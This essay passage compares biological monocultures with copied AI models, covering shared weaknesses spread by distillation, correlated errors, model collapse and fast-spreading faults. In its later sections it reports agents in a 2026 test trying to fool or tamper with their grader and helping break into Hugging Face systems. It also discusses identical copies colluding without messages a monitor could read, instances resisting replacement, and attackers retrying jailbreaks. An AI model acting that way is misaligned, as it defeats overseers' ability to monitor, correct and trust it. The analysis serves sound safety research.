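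CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage without any software diversity by sending the update to a few computers first, a practice it later adopted. A farmer who tests a new seed on one plot takes the same precaution. Blight could reach every potato field whatever farmers did, but software companies decide when each copy changes.

Uniformity can also help people notice trouble. *Software Monocultures*, an opinion article in Architecture & Governance, argues that when hundreds of computers run the same programs, one that behaves strangely stands out. But it concedes that companies that had standardised on Windows and CrowdStrike went completely offline. Comparing computers cannot reveal a fault when they all fail together.

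### Inputs that defeat several AI models

AI models sold under different names often have similar designs and learn from overlapping data. Many developers also use distillation, training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether students with the same teacher have the same weaknesses.

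Their measure is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. For example, if the pool has eight models and the chosen share is all of them, the score is one-eighth when a single input defeats every model, and one when each model fails only on an input of its own. A low score means the models share weaknesses. Nobody can calculate the exact number for large models, so the researchers estimated it with a search that may use more inputs than necessary.

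They first tried the measure on programs that recognise handwritten digits. It took more distinct inputs to defeat a pool of programs with different designs and training than a pool whose members differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on images that a single teacher had labelled. Fewer distinct inputs were now enough to defeat 85 per cent of the pool, although each program was about as hard to fool as before.

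The main experiments tested language models with requests for harmful material. An input defeated a model if it made the model give a harmful answer. The researchers trained two pools on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then on those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of distinct inputs they needed to defeat every model in each pool.

| | Eight models from five developers | Five Qwen models and one Llama model |
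|---|---|---|
| Before training on a shared teacher | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs | 3.8 | 1.7 |

By the end, the count had fallen by 29 per cent in the larger pool and 47 per cent in the smaller one. The smaller pool started with less variety because five of its six models came from the same family.

Part of the fall may have come from training that made each model weaker. In a third pool, of ten small models, the score for defeating 85 per cent of the models fell by 15 per cent, while the models' average individual resistance fell by 5.3 per cent. These percentages measure different things, but the rough comparison suggests that the models' weaknesses also became more alike. The language-model results mainly compare each pool with its earlier state. A comparison with models that each learned from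 a different teacher would show more clearly how much of the effect came from sharing a teacher.

A popular teacher model can give the same weakness to models that otherwise differ, as Texas cytoplasm did to corn hybrids. Using models from several companies may therefore protect a buyer less than it seems to.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A teacher model can also pass on traits that do not appear in its outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers that contained no reference to animals. They then trained a fresh copy of the same original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

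Unwanted traits passed on in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher model malicious, students trained on numbers it generated sometimes gave violent or criminal advice, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, the versions that developers start from when they make more specialised ones. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did pass the preference to each other, but according to an OpenAI developer they had started training from the same initial weights. The researchers also gave a mathematical argument that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step of training to imitate the teacher on any data will not move it away from the teacher's behaviour, and will generally bring it closer.

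The result resembles a disease that can infect only one genotype, because the number sequences pass the trait only to models whose weights are similar enough to the teacher's. Unlike a disease, the trait does not spread by contact. Reading the numbers during ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so the trait passes on only if a developer trains a model on them. A developer can also avoid the problem by using a teacher with a different base model, much as a farmer might plant a variety that the local race of blight cannot infect.

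Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain why the model pools that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested became more alike, because the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, had different base models from most of their students. More likely, the students picked up the same habits from the visible content of the same examples. A different base model may therefore protect a student from a teacher's hidden traits but not from its ordinary weaknesses.

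### How much agreement is too much?

Researchers have often reported that AI models agree with each other, and make the same mistakes, more often than expected. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this finding depends on how much agreement one expects.

Suppose that two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree 68 per cent of the time. Now suppose that both models always answer half the questions correctly because they are easy, and that each is right 60 per cent of the time on the other half, which still gives each an overall score of 80 per cent. The models agree on all the easy questions and, by chance alone, on 52 per cent of the hard ones, or 76 per cent in total. An analyst who ignored difficulty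 would find eight percentage points of excess agreement, even though the models agreed on the hard questions only as often as chance predicts.

Jo and colleagues tested this on two collections of results, one with 72 language models and the other with 451. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question greatly reduced the excess agreement, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement count as normal.

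The amount of excess agreement found also depends on which models are compared. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost none, because questions that all these models got wrong looked difficult. When they added models from other companies, which could answer some of those questions, the OpenAI models' shared mistakes became visible. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when it is most complete, just as a botanist who has seen only potatoes that succumb to blight may conclude that no potato could survive it.

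Despite their objection, Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists in the larger collection. The models there fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their abilities or the subjects they were good at.

When a company uses one model to check another and both make the same mistake, the remedy depends on the cause. Replacing one of the models could help if they fail because they learned from the same teacher, but if the question is hard for every model, the company needs a better model or a human expert.

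Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended questions and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers when it processed them together. Compression works by finding repeated patterns, so if the combined file is unusually small, the two models probably write in similar ways. They then gave the same models ten standard tests and counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer, correcting for how often other models chose matching wrong answers to the same question. This correction deals with part of the objection about difficulty.

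Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes in all ten tests. Among roughly the fifth of pairs that differed most, the excess of shared mistakes was about half as large as among the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and was statistically distinguishable from noise in only four of the tests when each was analysed separately. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relationship with shared mistakes when Tieman and Markou controlled only for ability. They compared existing models, so their results do not show that changing how a model writes could by itself make its mistakes more independent.

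## What separates the collapses from the survivors

Each of these biological populations was uniform in some respect, but only some of them collapsed.

| Case | What was uniform | What attacked it | Was an alternative ready? | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish potato | Lack of resistance, in every common variety | Late blight | No | Over 30 years to a partly resistant variety |
| Gros Michel banana | The whole plant, across the export trade | Panama disease | Yes, but exporters rejected it | About 60 years from first wilting to the switch |
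| American corn | Texas cytoplasm, in 85–90% of plants | Southern corn leaf blight, race T | Yes | Two years |
| New Zealand mud snail | Each clone, among many | A sterilising flatworm | Yes, other clones and sexual snails | Other clones took over in 7–10 years |
| Amazon molly | The species, a single clone | Harmful mutations | No | No collapse in about 100,000 years |
| Bdelloid rotifers | Each line, though lines differ | Fungi and similar parasites | Yes, other lines | No collapse of the group in 50 million years |
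| Marbled crayfish | The whole species | Nothing serious so far | No | No collapse in about 40 years |
| Asian rice | Lack of resistance in cultivated varieties | Grassy stunt virus | Partly, one wild sample in a gene bank | About five years |

The eight cases cannot show how much uniformity contributed to the outcomes, because they differ in many ways and biologists know them for their striking outcomes. Experiments can vary genetic diversity while keeping other conditions the same, and several teams have pooled results from such experiments.

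### Pooled evidence on diversity and disease

By 2012 it was "conventional wisdom" that diverse populations suffer less disease, in the words of a review by King and Lively that Gibson and Nguyen quote. It was less clear how strong the effect was or how much diversity a wild population needs.

Of Gibson and Nguyen's 102 studies, 55 compared mixtures of crop varieties with single varieties, and the mixtures had about half as much disease. The reduction is 42 per cent if each study counts once, however many trials it included. In 25 experiments on other hosts, mostly animals, varied populations had about 18 per cent less disease (confidence interval 1 to 32 per cent). The remaining 22 studies surveyed wild populations and found no consistent link between diversity and disease.

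Crop mixtures may do so well partly because of how researchers choose them. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, they already knew which varieties resisted the disease, whereas in 22 of the 25 other experiments they combined genotypes without knowing this. Gibson and Nguyen therefore regard the crop result as a best case. *From cultivar mixtures to allelic mixtures*, a field trial of wheat, found less disease in mixtures overall but advises against relying on random mixing because the results varied so much.

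Genetic diversity may protect plants outside farm fields from disease as much as it protects crops. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Plant genetic diversity affects multiple trophic levels and trophic interactions*, pooled 413 studies and found that diversity reduced plant disease by about 1.1 standard deviations in both farmland and grassland. The difference in benefit between crops and other hosts may therefore be partly a difference between plants and animals. Gibson and Nguyen could not rule this out, because only three of their experiments used non-crop plants.

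Adding more genotypes does not always add protection. In Wan and colleagues' pooled data, the combined benefit against pests, weeds and diseases was smaller in studies that added more genotypes, except in forests. But *Optimizing Plant Disease Management in Agricultural Ecosystems Through Rational In-Crop Diversification* reports that potato mixtures reduced late blight more when they contained more varieties and when those varieties differed more in resistance, while the level of resistance made little difference. An extra variety probably helps only if the local strain of the disease infects it less easily than the varieties around it.

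In *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019) pooled 67 results from 23 studies, leaving out crops, and found that genetic diversity generally protected both sexual and asexual hosts from parasites. Gibson and Nguyen put the average benefit in that analysis at 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 0.42 they found for non-crop hosts in their own. The two analyses share 14 studies, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

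Two studies disagree about when host diversity helps. Ekroth and colleagues found that it protected hosts from microparasites, such as bacteria and viruses, but not from larger parasites such as lice, and that the effect was stronger in the field than in the laboratory. Gibson and Nguyen found neither pattern, and suggest that three field surveys with large effects may have influenced the earlier result.

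Paplauskas combined data from both analyses and found a smaller average benefit, 0.29 standard deviations. When researchers increased diversity by outbreeding hosts or combining chosen genotypes, parasites did worse by about half a standard deviation, but naturally more varied populations had no fewer parasites. Paplauskas's claim that diversity protects only against parasites of a single host species may be too strong, because the estimates for parasites with several hosts also suggested protection, though less clearly. Nearly all the results for uniform parasite populations came from laboratories, and most of those for varied ones came from the field, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the parasites' diversity from that of the setting.

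Diversity may still protect wild populations, even though surveys find no overall link between diversity and parasites. If parasites spread more easily among similar hosts, uniform populations should have more of them. But parasites that repeatedly reduce common genotypes also keep their hosts varied, so the most heavily infected populations may be the most diverse. Two of the strongest correlations between high diversity and heavy infection in Gibson and Nguyen's data come from snails and flatworms. Less diversity did go with more parasites in island populations, where isolation may limit how far hosts can evolve, and in threatened animals, though the data covered only three threatened species.

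Field surveys can also miss groups that have already died. *Living with relatives offsets the harm caused by pathogens in natural populations* (Bensch, O'Connor and Cornwallis, 2021) pooled 75 studies of 56 species to find out whether close relatives die more often when they live together. In experiments that controlled pathogens, living with relatives was clearly worse for survival when pathogens were present than when they were absent. Without pathogens, relatives tended to survive better than unrelated animals, although this could have been chance. Studies that observed pathogens without controlling them found almost no effect.

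Uniformity also makes the outcome less predictable. In the experiments that Bensch and colleagues pooled, death rates under attack varied about 2.4 times as much, relative to the average, among groups of relatives as among groups of unrelated individuals. Paplauskas found no effect of diversity on the variation in parasites' success across all hosts, but among asexual hosts, greater diversity roughly halved it. One experiment on bacteria supplied 49 of the 211 results and may have strongly influenced this figure. Still, both findings fit the result from the field of ten genotypes, where mixing made a rare total loss much less likely.

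### Five conditions that recur

Five conditions recur in the collapses. The hosts shared a trait that the enemy exploited, they lived in close contact, the enemy could adapt faster than the hosts, nobody had a replacement ready, and people depended heavily on the uniform population. Each condition has also occurred without a collapse.

A shared weakness does no harm until something exploits it. American farmers had good harvests from Texas corn until race T spread. Differences in other traits do not protect a population that shares a weakness, as the many varieties of Irish potato and American corn showed. If the shared trait is resistance, uniformity may be an advantage, as it probably is for marbled crayfish exposed to crayfish plague. *Genetic resistance and specificity in sister taxa of Daphnia* describes a water flea, *Daphnia similis*, in which nobody has found any microparasite, and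 suggests that diversity may matter less to such resistant hosts.

Close contact is dangerous mainly when an enemy is present. Sterile soldiers have evolved at least six times among aphids that live in clonal groups. These aphids are crowded and genetically alike, but most live in galls, growths on plants that protect them from pathogens, according to Bensch and colleagues. Clonal animals are also more common than their sexual relatives at high altitudes and latitudes and in disturbed habitats, as *Extensive variation in chromosome number and genome size* notes. Biologists usually explain this by how quickly clones multiply and what conditions their genotypes tolerate, but a shortage of enemies might also help.

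A pathogen's ability to adapt probably mattered less at the start of the great crop epidemics than it did later. The potato blight could already infect every common Irish variety when it arrived, and the strains that attacked Texas-cytoplasm corn and Cavendish bananas probably existed before they spread. Later, new races evolved that overcame the resistance genes breeders had added to potatoes and rice.

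Fast-adapting parasites do not always single out clones. The gibel carp, a freshwater fish, has sexual and clonal forms that live together. *A Long Temporal Study of Parasitism in Asexual-Sexual Populations of Carassius gibelio* (Pakosta, Vetešník and Šimková, 2018) followed both forms for four years and found that parasites infected similar proportions of each. In the first and last years, the sexual fish carried more external parasites. In New Zealand lakes, by contrast, parasitic worms do adapt to common snail clones, but other snails replace those clones and the population survives.

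A ready replacement doesn't prevent an epidemic, but it can make recovery much faster if growers can adopt it easily, as corn growers could and banana exporters could not. Marbled crayfish and Amazon mollies have no replacement genotype in reserve, but they have not yet needed one.

Heavy dependence on one crop or variety makes a failure worse but does not cause it. Farmers in East Java and Bali relied heavily on IR36 rice, but breeders had successors ready when pests adapted to it. The Scottish Highlanders relied on potatoes almost as much as the Irish, but far fewer of them died when the crop failed.

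A shared weakness, close contact and a pathogen that can exploit the weakness determine whether an outbreak grows. The availability of a replacement determines how long the shortage lasts, and people's dependence on the crop determines how much they suffer. These effects multiply. If a crop supplies a tenth of people's food and a sixth of one harvest is lost, they lose less than 2 per cent of a year's food. If it supplies four-fifths of their food and nine-tenths of the harvest is lost for three years, they lose more than two years' worth. Two equally uniform crops can therefore cause very different amounts of harm when they fail.

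### Sudden collapse and slow decay

The conditions above concern disease, and most have little to do with the build-up of harmful mutations, which can weaken even a clone with no natural enemies.

An epidemic needs many hosts with the same weakness at the same time. Muller's ratchet needs a lineage that cannot remove harmful mutations through recombination, but its members can differ. A lake with a hundred different snail clones may be well protected against a worm that can infect only one of them, but mutations can still build up in all hundred. The plants in a field of hybrid corn may be identical, but corn reproduces sexually, so breeders can recombine its genes and select against harmful mutations. Texas corn failed because of a gene that every plant already had, not because harmful mutations had built up.

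A larger population also slows the ratchet but can make disease spread more easily. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 clonal animals, about 67 carried the fewest mutations. With a million animals and the same mutation rate, about 6,700 would, and the ratchet would almost stop. But a larger population gives a disease more hosts and may be more crowded. If crowding doubled the contacts per case in the mixed field of ten genotypes, each case would cause 1.2 infections instead of 0.6, and the outbreak would grow.

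The speed of a collapse alone is not enough to tell whether disease or mutational decay caused it. Panama disease took decades to push Gros Michel bananas out of the export trade, though the plants were not deteriorating genetically. Mutational decay normally takes many more generations, and the best estimate for the Amazon molly is thousands.

The evidence for decay is also less consistent. Jaron, Bast and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic Features of Parthenogenetic Animals*, compared published genomes from 26 animals that reproduce without fertilisation, representing at least 18 separate losses of sex. They looked for features that earlier studies had linked to asexuality, such as unusually different copies of the same gene or many genes borrowed from other organisms. No feature appeared in most of the 18 groups. *Parallel loss of sexual reproduction in field populations of a brown alga*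 notes that, contrary to theory, asexual populations are often as diverse as their sexual relatives and adapt as quickly. Harmful mutations have built up in some clones, such as the asexual stick insects, but this does not mean that every clone is decaying.

We can therefore learn little about one process from evidence about the other. The Irish famine does not show that clones deteriorate over generations, and a single variety of potato can be vulnerable to blight even though the Amazon molly has survived for a long time. The pooled experiments on diversity measured infections, parasite numbers and deaths, not the build-up of harmful mutations, so they cannot establish how long a clone can last. The rarity of old asexual species has several possible explanations, so it does not show that disease wiped out the others.

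Epidemics and harmful mutations also need different remedies. Planting several clones together can slow an epidemic, but it does not remove the mutations each clone carries. Gene conversion can repair a damaged gene but cannot create a resistance gene that neither copy contains.

Disease and mutation can make each other worse, as they did in Howard and Lively's simulations. Applying this explanation to a real clone requires evidence that parasites have reduced its numbers and that its mutations have built up.

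## Which lessons carry over to copied minds

Cells pass on some of the mistakes they make when copying DNA, but a computer can catch practically all of its copying errors. It calculates a short number, called a checksum, from the file that stores a copied mind, and the recipient repeats the calculation. If even one bit has changed, the two numbers will almost certainly differ, and the recipient can fetch the file again. A randomly damaged file would pass a 256-bit checksum about once in 10⁷⁷ tries.

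Muller's ratchet does not apply to stored copies, because the rate of new harmful mutations, U in Haigh's formula, is effectively zero. Every copy therefore belongs to the least-mutated class, however small the population. Chao's viruses weakened because he kept restarting each line from a single individual, but a company could restart a model from a single file a thousand times without weakening it.

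A copy can still change once it is running. An instance that keeps learning may pick up a bad habit and pass it to any copies its owner later makes of it. The owner can restore an earlier saved version, but the instance then loses everything it has learned since, which might be a week of work for an AI model or thirty years of memories for a brain emulation.

### Models that learn from models

AI has something like a ratchet, but it comes from training rather than copying. Developers often train a new model partly on text that older models wrote. If each generation learns only from the previous one, quality falls, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when developers add too little fresh real data.

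*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares retraining on a single parent's output to asexual reproduction. In the paper's simplest model, a child AI learns from n samples of its parent's output. If the parent produces something only rarely, the samples may not include it, and the child never learns it. On average, the line loses 1/n of its remaining diversity in each generation. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 140 generations.

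A real network collapsed much faster. Gilestro trained a small image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then in each later round trained a fresh network only on images the previous one had generated. After fifteen rounds only one kind remained. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of the training data in each round, all thirty kinds survived.

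As with the ratchet, once every model in a line has lost something, no later model can learn it from its parent. But the line loses rare knowledge by chance, whereas a clone under the ratchet accumulates harmful mutations, and Gilestro's model does not include mutation. This loss is also much easier to remedy. If real samples are a small minority of the training data, one real sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the diversity of the real data, and ten preserve 95 per cent, regardless of the amount of model-written data. Preserving rare knowledge takes more real samples, because something that appears once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63 per cent chance of turning up in a sample of 10,000.

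Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether more varied sets of models decline more slowly. They started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training, each model wrote continuations of real passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the models for the next round of training, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text that none of them had trained on.

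The single model did best only if the experiment stopped within the first two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average in both model families tested. The group of sixteen began badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved as the others declined. With a larger model, the best group size after ten rounds rose from four to sixteen. Replacing 10 per cent of the model-written text with real text helped the single model most, but hardly changed which group size was best.

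Hodel and West cite the Irish potato famine as a warning about monocultures, but variety helped their models differently from how it helps a mixed field, where resistant plants hinder the spread of a fungus. The models seem to have benefited because each one learned from text that differed from its own. Part of the benefit may instead come from the models in larger groups training on less text, since poor text harms a model less when it trains on less of it. Hodel and West checked this and other explanations and concluded that none fully accounted for the result.

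Gilestro's mathematics also suggests that pooling does little for rare knowledge. If only one of four models still produces a rare fact, the pooled output is more likely to contain it than a randomly chosen model's output, but the output of the other three dilutes it. For very rare items, the two effects cancel out.

Variety among models also cannot replace reliable data from outside them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) analyzes networks of models that train on each other's output. To avoid collapse, every model needs a direct or indirect path from a reliable source, such as human data, but even that may not be enough. In one example, a model learns from both a reliable source and a model that trains only on its own output, and both models collapse. The proofs cover simpler statistical models than today's chatbots.

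Model collapse is a risk for a line of models that learn from one another. Developers can reverse it if they have kept the original data or an earlier model. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10 to 20 per cent of their training data was synthetic.

### Attackers who choose their targets

A person who attacks AI models has as much to gain as a parasite from specialising in common types, because an attack that works on one instance of a popular model should work on most others. The lesson about common types therefore carries over, but attackers differ from parasites in ways that make the danger harder to predict.

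A person can design an attack on a copied mind, whereas a fungus has to wait for a useful mutation. If the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can practise on an identical copy in private. Even without the weights, a user can often rewind a conversation and try again. The instance does not remember the previous attempt, so, as some AI researchers point out, only the human learns. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

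Attackers can also keep methods that worked on an old model, so a model revived years later would still be vulnerable to them. In Red Queen cycles, by contrast, a genotype that becomes rare can recover because parasites lose the ability to infect it. Rarity may still help a model a little, because few people bother to attack an obscure one. But if its developer trained it on the output of a popular model, an attack designed for the popular model may work on it too.

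Copied minds can also fail without an attacker. If a model misreads a certain kind of date, every instance will do so on the first day such a date appears, and a careful search for attackers would miss the flaw. The nearest biological equivalent is an inherited disease that every member of a clone carries but that appears only in certain conditions.

### Spread against repair

Developers have a great advantage over plant breeders because they can change every copy within hours. Suppose one copy picks up a fault that it passes on in its messages, and the number of faulty copies doubles every 10 minutes. After 30 doublings, or five hours, more than a billion copies have the fault. The number of copies affected therefore depends heavily on when a fix arrives.

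| Time until every copy has the fix | Copies with the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 64 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 |
| 3 hours | about 262,000 |
| 4 hours | about 17 million |
| 5 hours | about 1.1 billion |

The outcome depends on how many times a fault doubles before it is repaired. Corn blight produced a new generation only every ten days, but American seed companies needed two years to replace the susceptible seed. A model's developer may need only an hour to repair a fault. But if the fault doubled every minute, it would reach a billion copies in half an hour, and an hour-long repair would come too late.

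A fault can start spreading as soon as it appears, so any delay in noticing it leaves less time to contain it. Banana growers spread Panama disease by planting suckers that looked healthy, and a software fault can be just as hard to see. If it causes no visible trouble for four hours, about 17 million copies will have it before anyone starts work on a fix.

The example also assumes that the fault starts in a single copy. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached millions of computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. A fault that started on one computer and doubled every 10 minutes would have reached only about 220 in that time.

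An update channel fast enough to repair every copy within an hour can also break them all in that time. Sending each change to a few copies first, as CrowdStrike later did, reduces that risk but delays urgent repairs. A developer could keep a fast channel for withdrawing changes and a slow one for introducing them, since returning to a version that has already run safely is less likely to cause new trouble.

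### When the repairers are copies too

If copies of the same model are used to find and repair the fault, and the fault stops them too, people have to do the work. If that takes three hours instead of one, the fault reaches about 262,000 copies instead of 64.

The repairers may also be working normally and still miss the problem. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss the same fault only once in a thousand times. Three copies with exactly the same blind spots will all miss it one time in ten, and their agreement will make the result look safer than it is.

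Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical bank whose fraud detection system uses five agents with different jobs, all versions of one base model. Criminals find a way of wording transactions that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents approve the payments, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Human auditors eventually find the pattern.

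Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to choose as reviewers. Some of the agreement may arise because all models are prone to certain wrong answers, as Jo and colleagues' work on question difficulty suggests, but a reviewer that makes the same mistake will miss it whatever the cause.

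How much protection a reviewer gives depends on what it shares with the instance under review. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* lists several possibilities, including the same weights, input text, stored memory and training reward. If a malicious document misleads one instance, a second instance with the same weights that never reads the document may notice that something is wrong. But if the flaw is in the weights, the second instance has the same flaw, and the developer needs a reviewer with a different training history.

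Copies might also be too cooperative to check each other. Some AI researchers suspect that if a developer trains a model to divide large tasks among its own instances, those instances may keep acting as a team even when asked to be opponents. These researchers compare AI systems with Pando, whose stems can be counted as separate trees or as a single organism. If a thousand instances behave like one organism, asking some of them to guard the others may achieve little.

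### Losing everything at once

The lesson about concentrated risk carries over almost unchanged. Suppose 1,000 minds each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The expected loss is 10 minds a year, whether they fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, more than 20 would fail in the same year less than once in 500 years, and the chance of losing all 1,000 in a given year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 on average, and the chance of this happening at least once in 50 years is about 39 per cent.

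A company that can restart all its copies the next morning might reasonably prefer one day of total failure in a century to ten small failures every year. The risk matters when a total failure prevents recovery, for example because the copies also run the power stations that supply their computers.

Dividing the minds into ten groups that fail independently keeps the expected loss at 10 minds but cuts the chance of losing all of them in a given year to 1 in 10²⁰. A few independent groups therefore provide most of the protection, as long as no weakness is common to all of them.

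Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, studied how such joint failures would affect competing lineages of AI models. They call an instance aligned if it spends some of its resources on serving people, and self-directed if it spends them all on copying itself. In their study, a shock such as a fault in shared weights or hardware occasionally hits every instance in a lineage at once. People then restore some instances, preferring those that were useful to them.

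A lineage with no aligned instances grows fastest until the first shock, which ends it if people restore only aligned instances and the lineage cannot restore itself. In Lo and Zhao's model, if a shock occurs in 2 per cent of generations and serving people takes a tenth of an aligned instance's resources, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 20 per cent of its instances aligned. The service works like insurance, because it uses a little of the lineage's resources in normal times and saves the lineage after a shared failure.

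This gives people another reason to be careful about letting AI systems repair themselves. With the same figures, aligned behaviour stops being an advantage once a lineage's capacity for self-repair exceeds about a fifth of the repair people can provide. This result comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has observed AI lineages competing in this way, but it shows how a lineage that no longer needs human repair could lose an incentive to be useful.

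### A thousand identical decisions

The insurance Lo and Zhao describe works only if instances in a lineage decide separately, so that some are aligned while others are not. If all of them make the same choice in each generation, the lineage gains nothing by varying that choice from one generation to the next. Copies that think alike may therefore be unable to spread their risks even when they want to.

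Crops and clonal plants offer no precedent for copies that choose what to do based on what they expect each other to do. The stems of an aspen clone may all come into leaf in the same week, but none of them does so because it expects the others to. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model are guiding 1,000 cars out of a flooded town, and there are two equally good roads. If the instances all have the same map and reason in the same way, they may send every car down the same road and cause a traffic jam, even though each decision looks sensible on its own.

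A simple remedy in this case is for each instance to pick a road at random, which will usually put between 470 and 530 cars on each road. AI models already choose their words with some randomness, so copies rarely behave exactly alike, but they can still share a preference. If every instance picks the northern road nine times out of ten, about 900 cars will still go north.

Identical reasoning can also help copies cooperate. An instance that knows others share its weights can, without communicating, be fairly sure what they will do by considering what it would do in their place. For example, if two halves of a rescue team of copies lost contact, they could still choose the same meeting point. The same ability would let instances act together against their developer's wishes, with no messages for a monitor to read.

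Large groups of agents have already acted together in ways their developer did not intend. Lo and Zhao describe a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode shows that a problem with one kind of agent can quickly spread to hundreds. It does not show that the agents reached the same decision separately, since agents can also influence one another.

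How copies see themselves may matter too. An instance that identifies with its own weights might resist being replaced, whereas one that identifies with a family of models might treat its successor as a later stage of itself. Some AI identity researchers think developers can influence which view a model takes. If so, millions of copies would adopt that view at once.

### What copies can learn about themselves

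Gwern Branwen's speculative essay *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines a world where people reproduce mainly by cloning and large clans of genetically identical people raise new members. Branwen bases this world on identical twins and asexual animals, and complains that science fiction treats human clones like AIs copied inside a computer. Even so, the essay suggests an advantage that might apply to copied minds.

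A clan would learn its own weaknesses. If its members tended to develop coeliac disease, the clan's cooks would stop using gluten, and children might grow up without learning they were vulnerable. Teachers who had taught thousands of nearly identical pupils would know where the next one would get stuck. Experiments would need far fewer people, because differences between subjects would hide less of the effect.

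Farmers could apply what they learned from one cloned potato plant to the others, though the plants themselves could not. What a developer learns from testing one instance of an AI model likewise applies to every other instance, and one repair can fix them all. An attacker who finds a weakness in one instance can also use it against the rest.

Branwen also warns that a treatment that works for one clan might fail for everyone else ("scientists can cure cancer in Mikes"), and that a clan would have little reason to test its discoveries on rivals or to publish them. Similarly, a safety test that works on one AI company's model may not work on another's, and companies may prefer to keep their findings secret.

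A clan member who left would also lose protections built into the clan's way of life, such as the gluten-free cooking. An AI model may likewise depend on filters and monitors that its developer runs alongside it. Someone who steals the weights, or runs the model in a new setting, gets the model's weaknesses without those protections.

### Archives and variety on demand

An archived model is in some ways a better reserve than a seed. Seeds must be regrown every few decades, which risks losing rare genes, but a model does not degrade as long as someone maintains the storage. Keeping copies in several places costs little. If a new version fails, the developer can restore the old one in minutes or hours, whereas rice breeders needed years to make use of a resistant wild plant.

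But an archive contains only what somebody put into it. A seed sample may contain many genotypes, while a stored model is only one. An older version may share the flaw the developer is trying to escape, just as an older corn line with Texas cytoplasm would have been useless against race T. The older version also lacks information about events after its training, and it needs suitable hardware and software to run.

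Gilestro tested a different use for old models. Three lineages of a small language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Some then merged with another lineage by averaging their weights, a form of recombination, and finished with an average accuracy of 27 per cent on the six skills. Others merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier, which Gilestro compares to a seed bank, and finished with 66 per cent. Lineages that never merged finished with 80 per cent.

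Gilestro also merged models that had specialised in different tasks, and the combined model did better overall than any of its parents. Merging caused the most damage when the parents had learned to answer the same kind of question in conflicting ways. In the six-generation experiment, though, something else that grew with each generation seems to have determined when the collapse began. Copied minds could therefore use recombination, but they do not need it to get rid of copying errors, and it can harm them.

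Archives can also help prevent model collapse. In Wu and colleagues' theory, a model that no longer changes counts as a stable source for others to learn from. Its mistakes remain but do not grow from one generation to the next.

Developers can also create diversity when they need it, which farmers cannot do once a crop is planted. They can give instances different instructions in seconds, or adjust a model's weights with extra training much faster than a breeder can produce a new variety. Training an independent model from scratch takes far more time and money. More expensive methods usually protect better. The cheaper ones may keep a thousand instances from all choosing the same road, but they often leave a flaw in the shared weights untouched.

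Companies may not use varied models even if developers can make them. Like a banana exporter, a company choosing an AI model has little reason to pay for variety that mostly benefits others, so it will probably buy the best model, even if every other company buys it too. In Hodel and West's experiment, the varied groups did worse at first, so anyone judging by the first round would have picked the single model.

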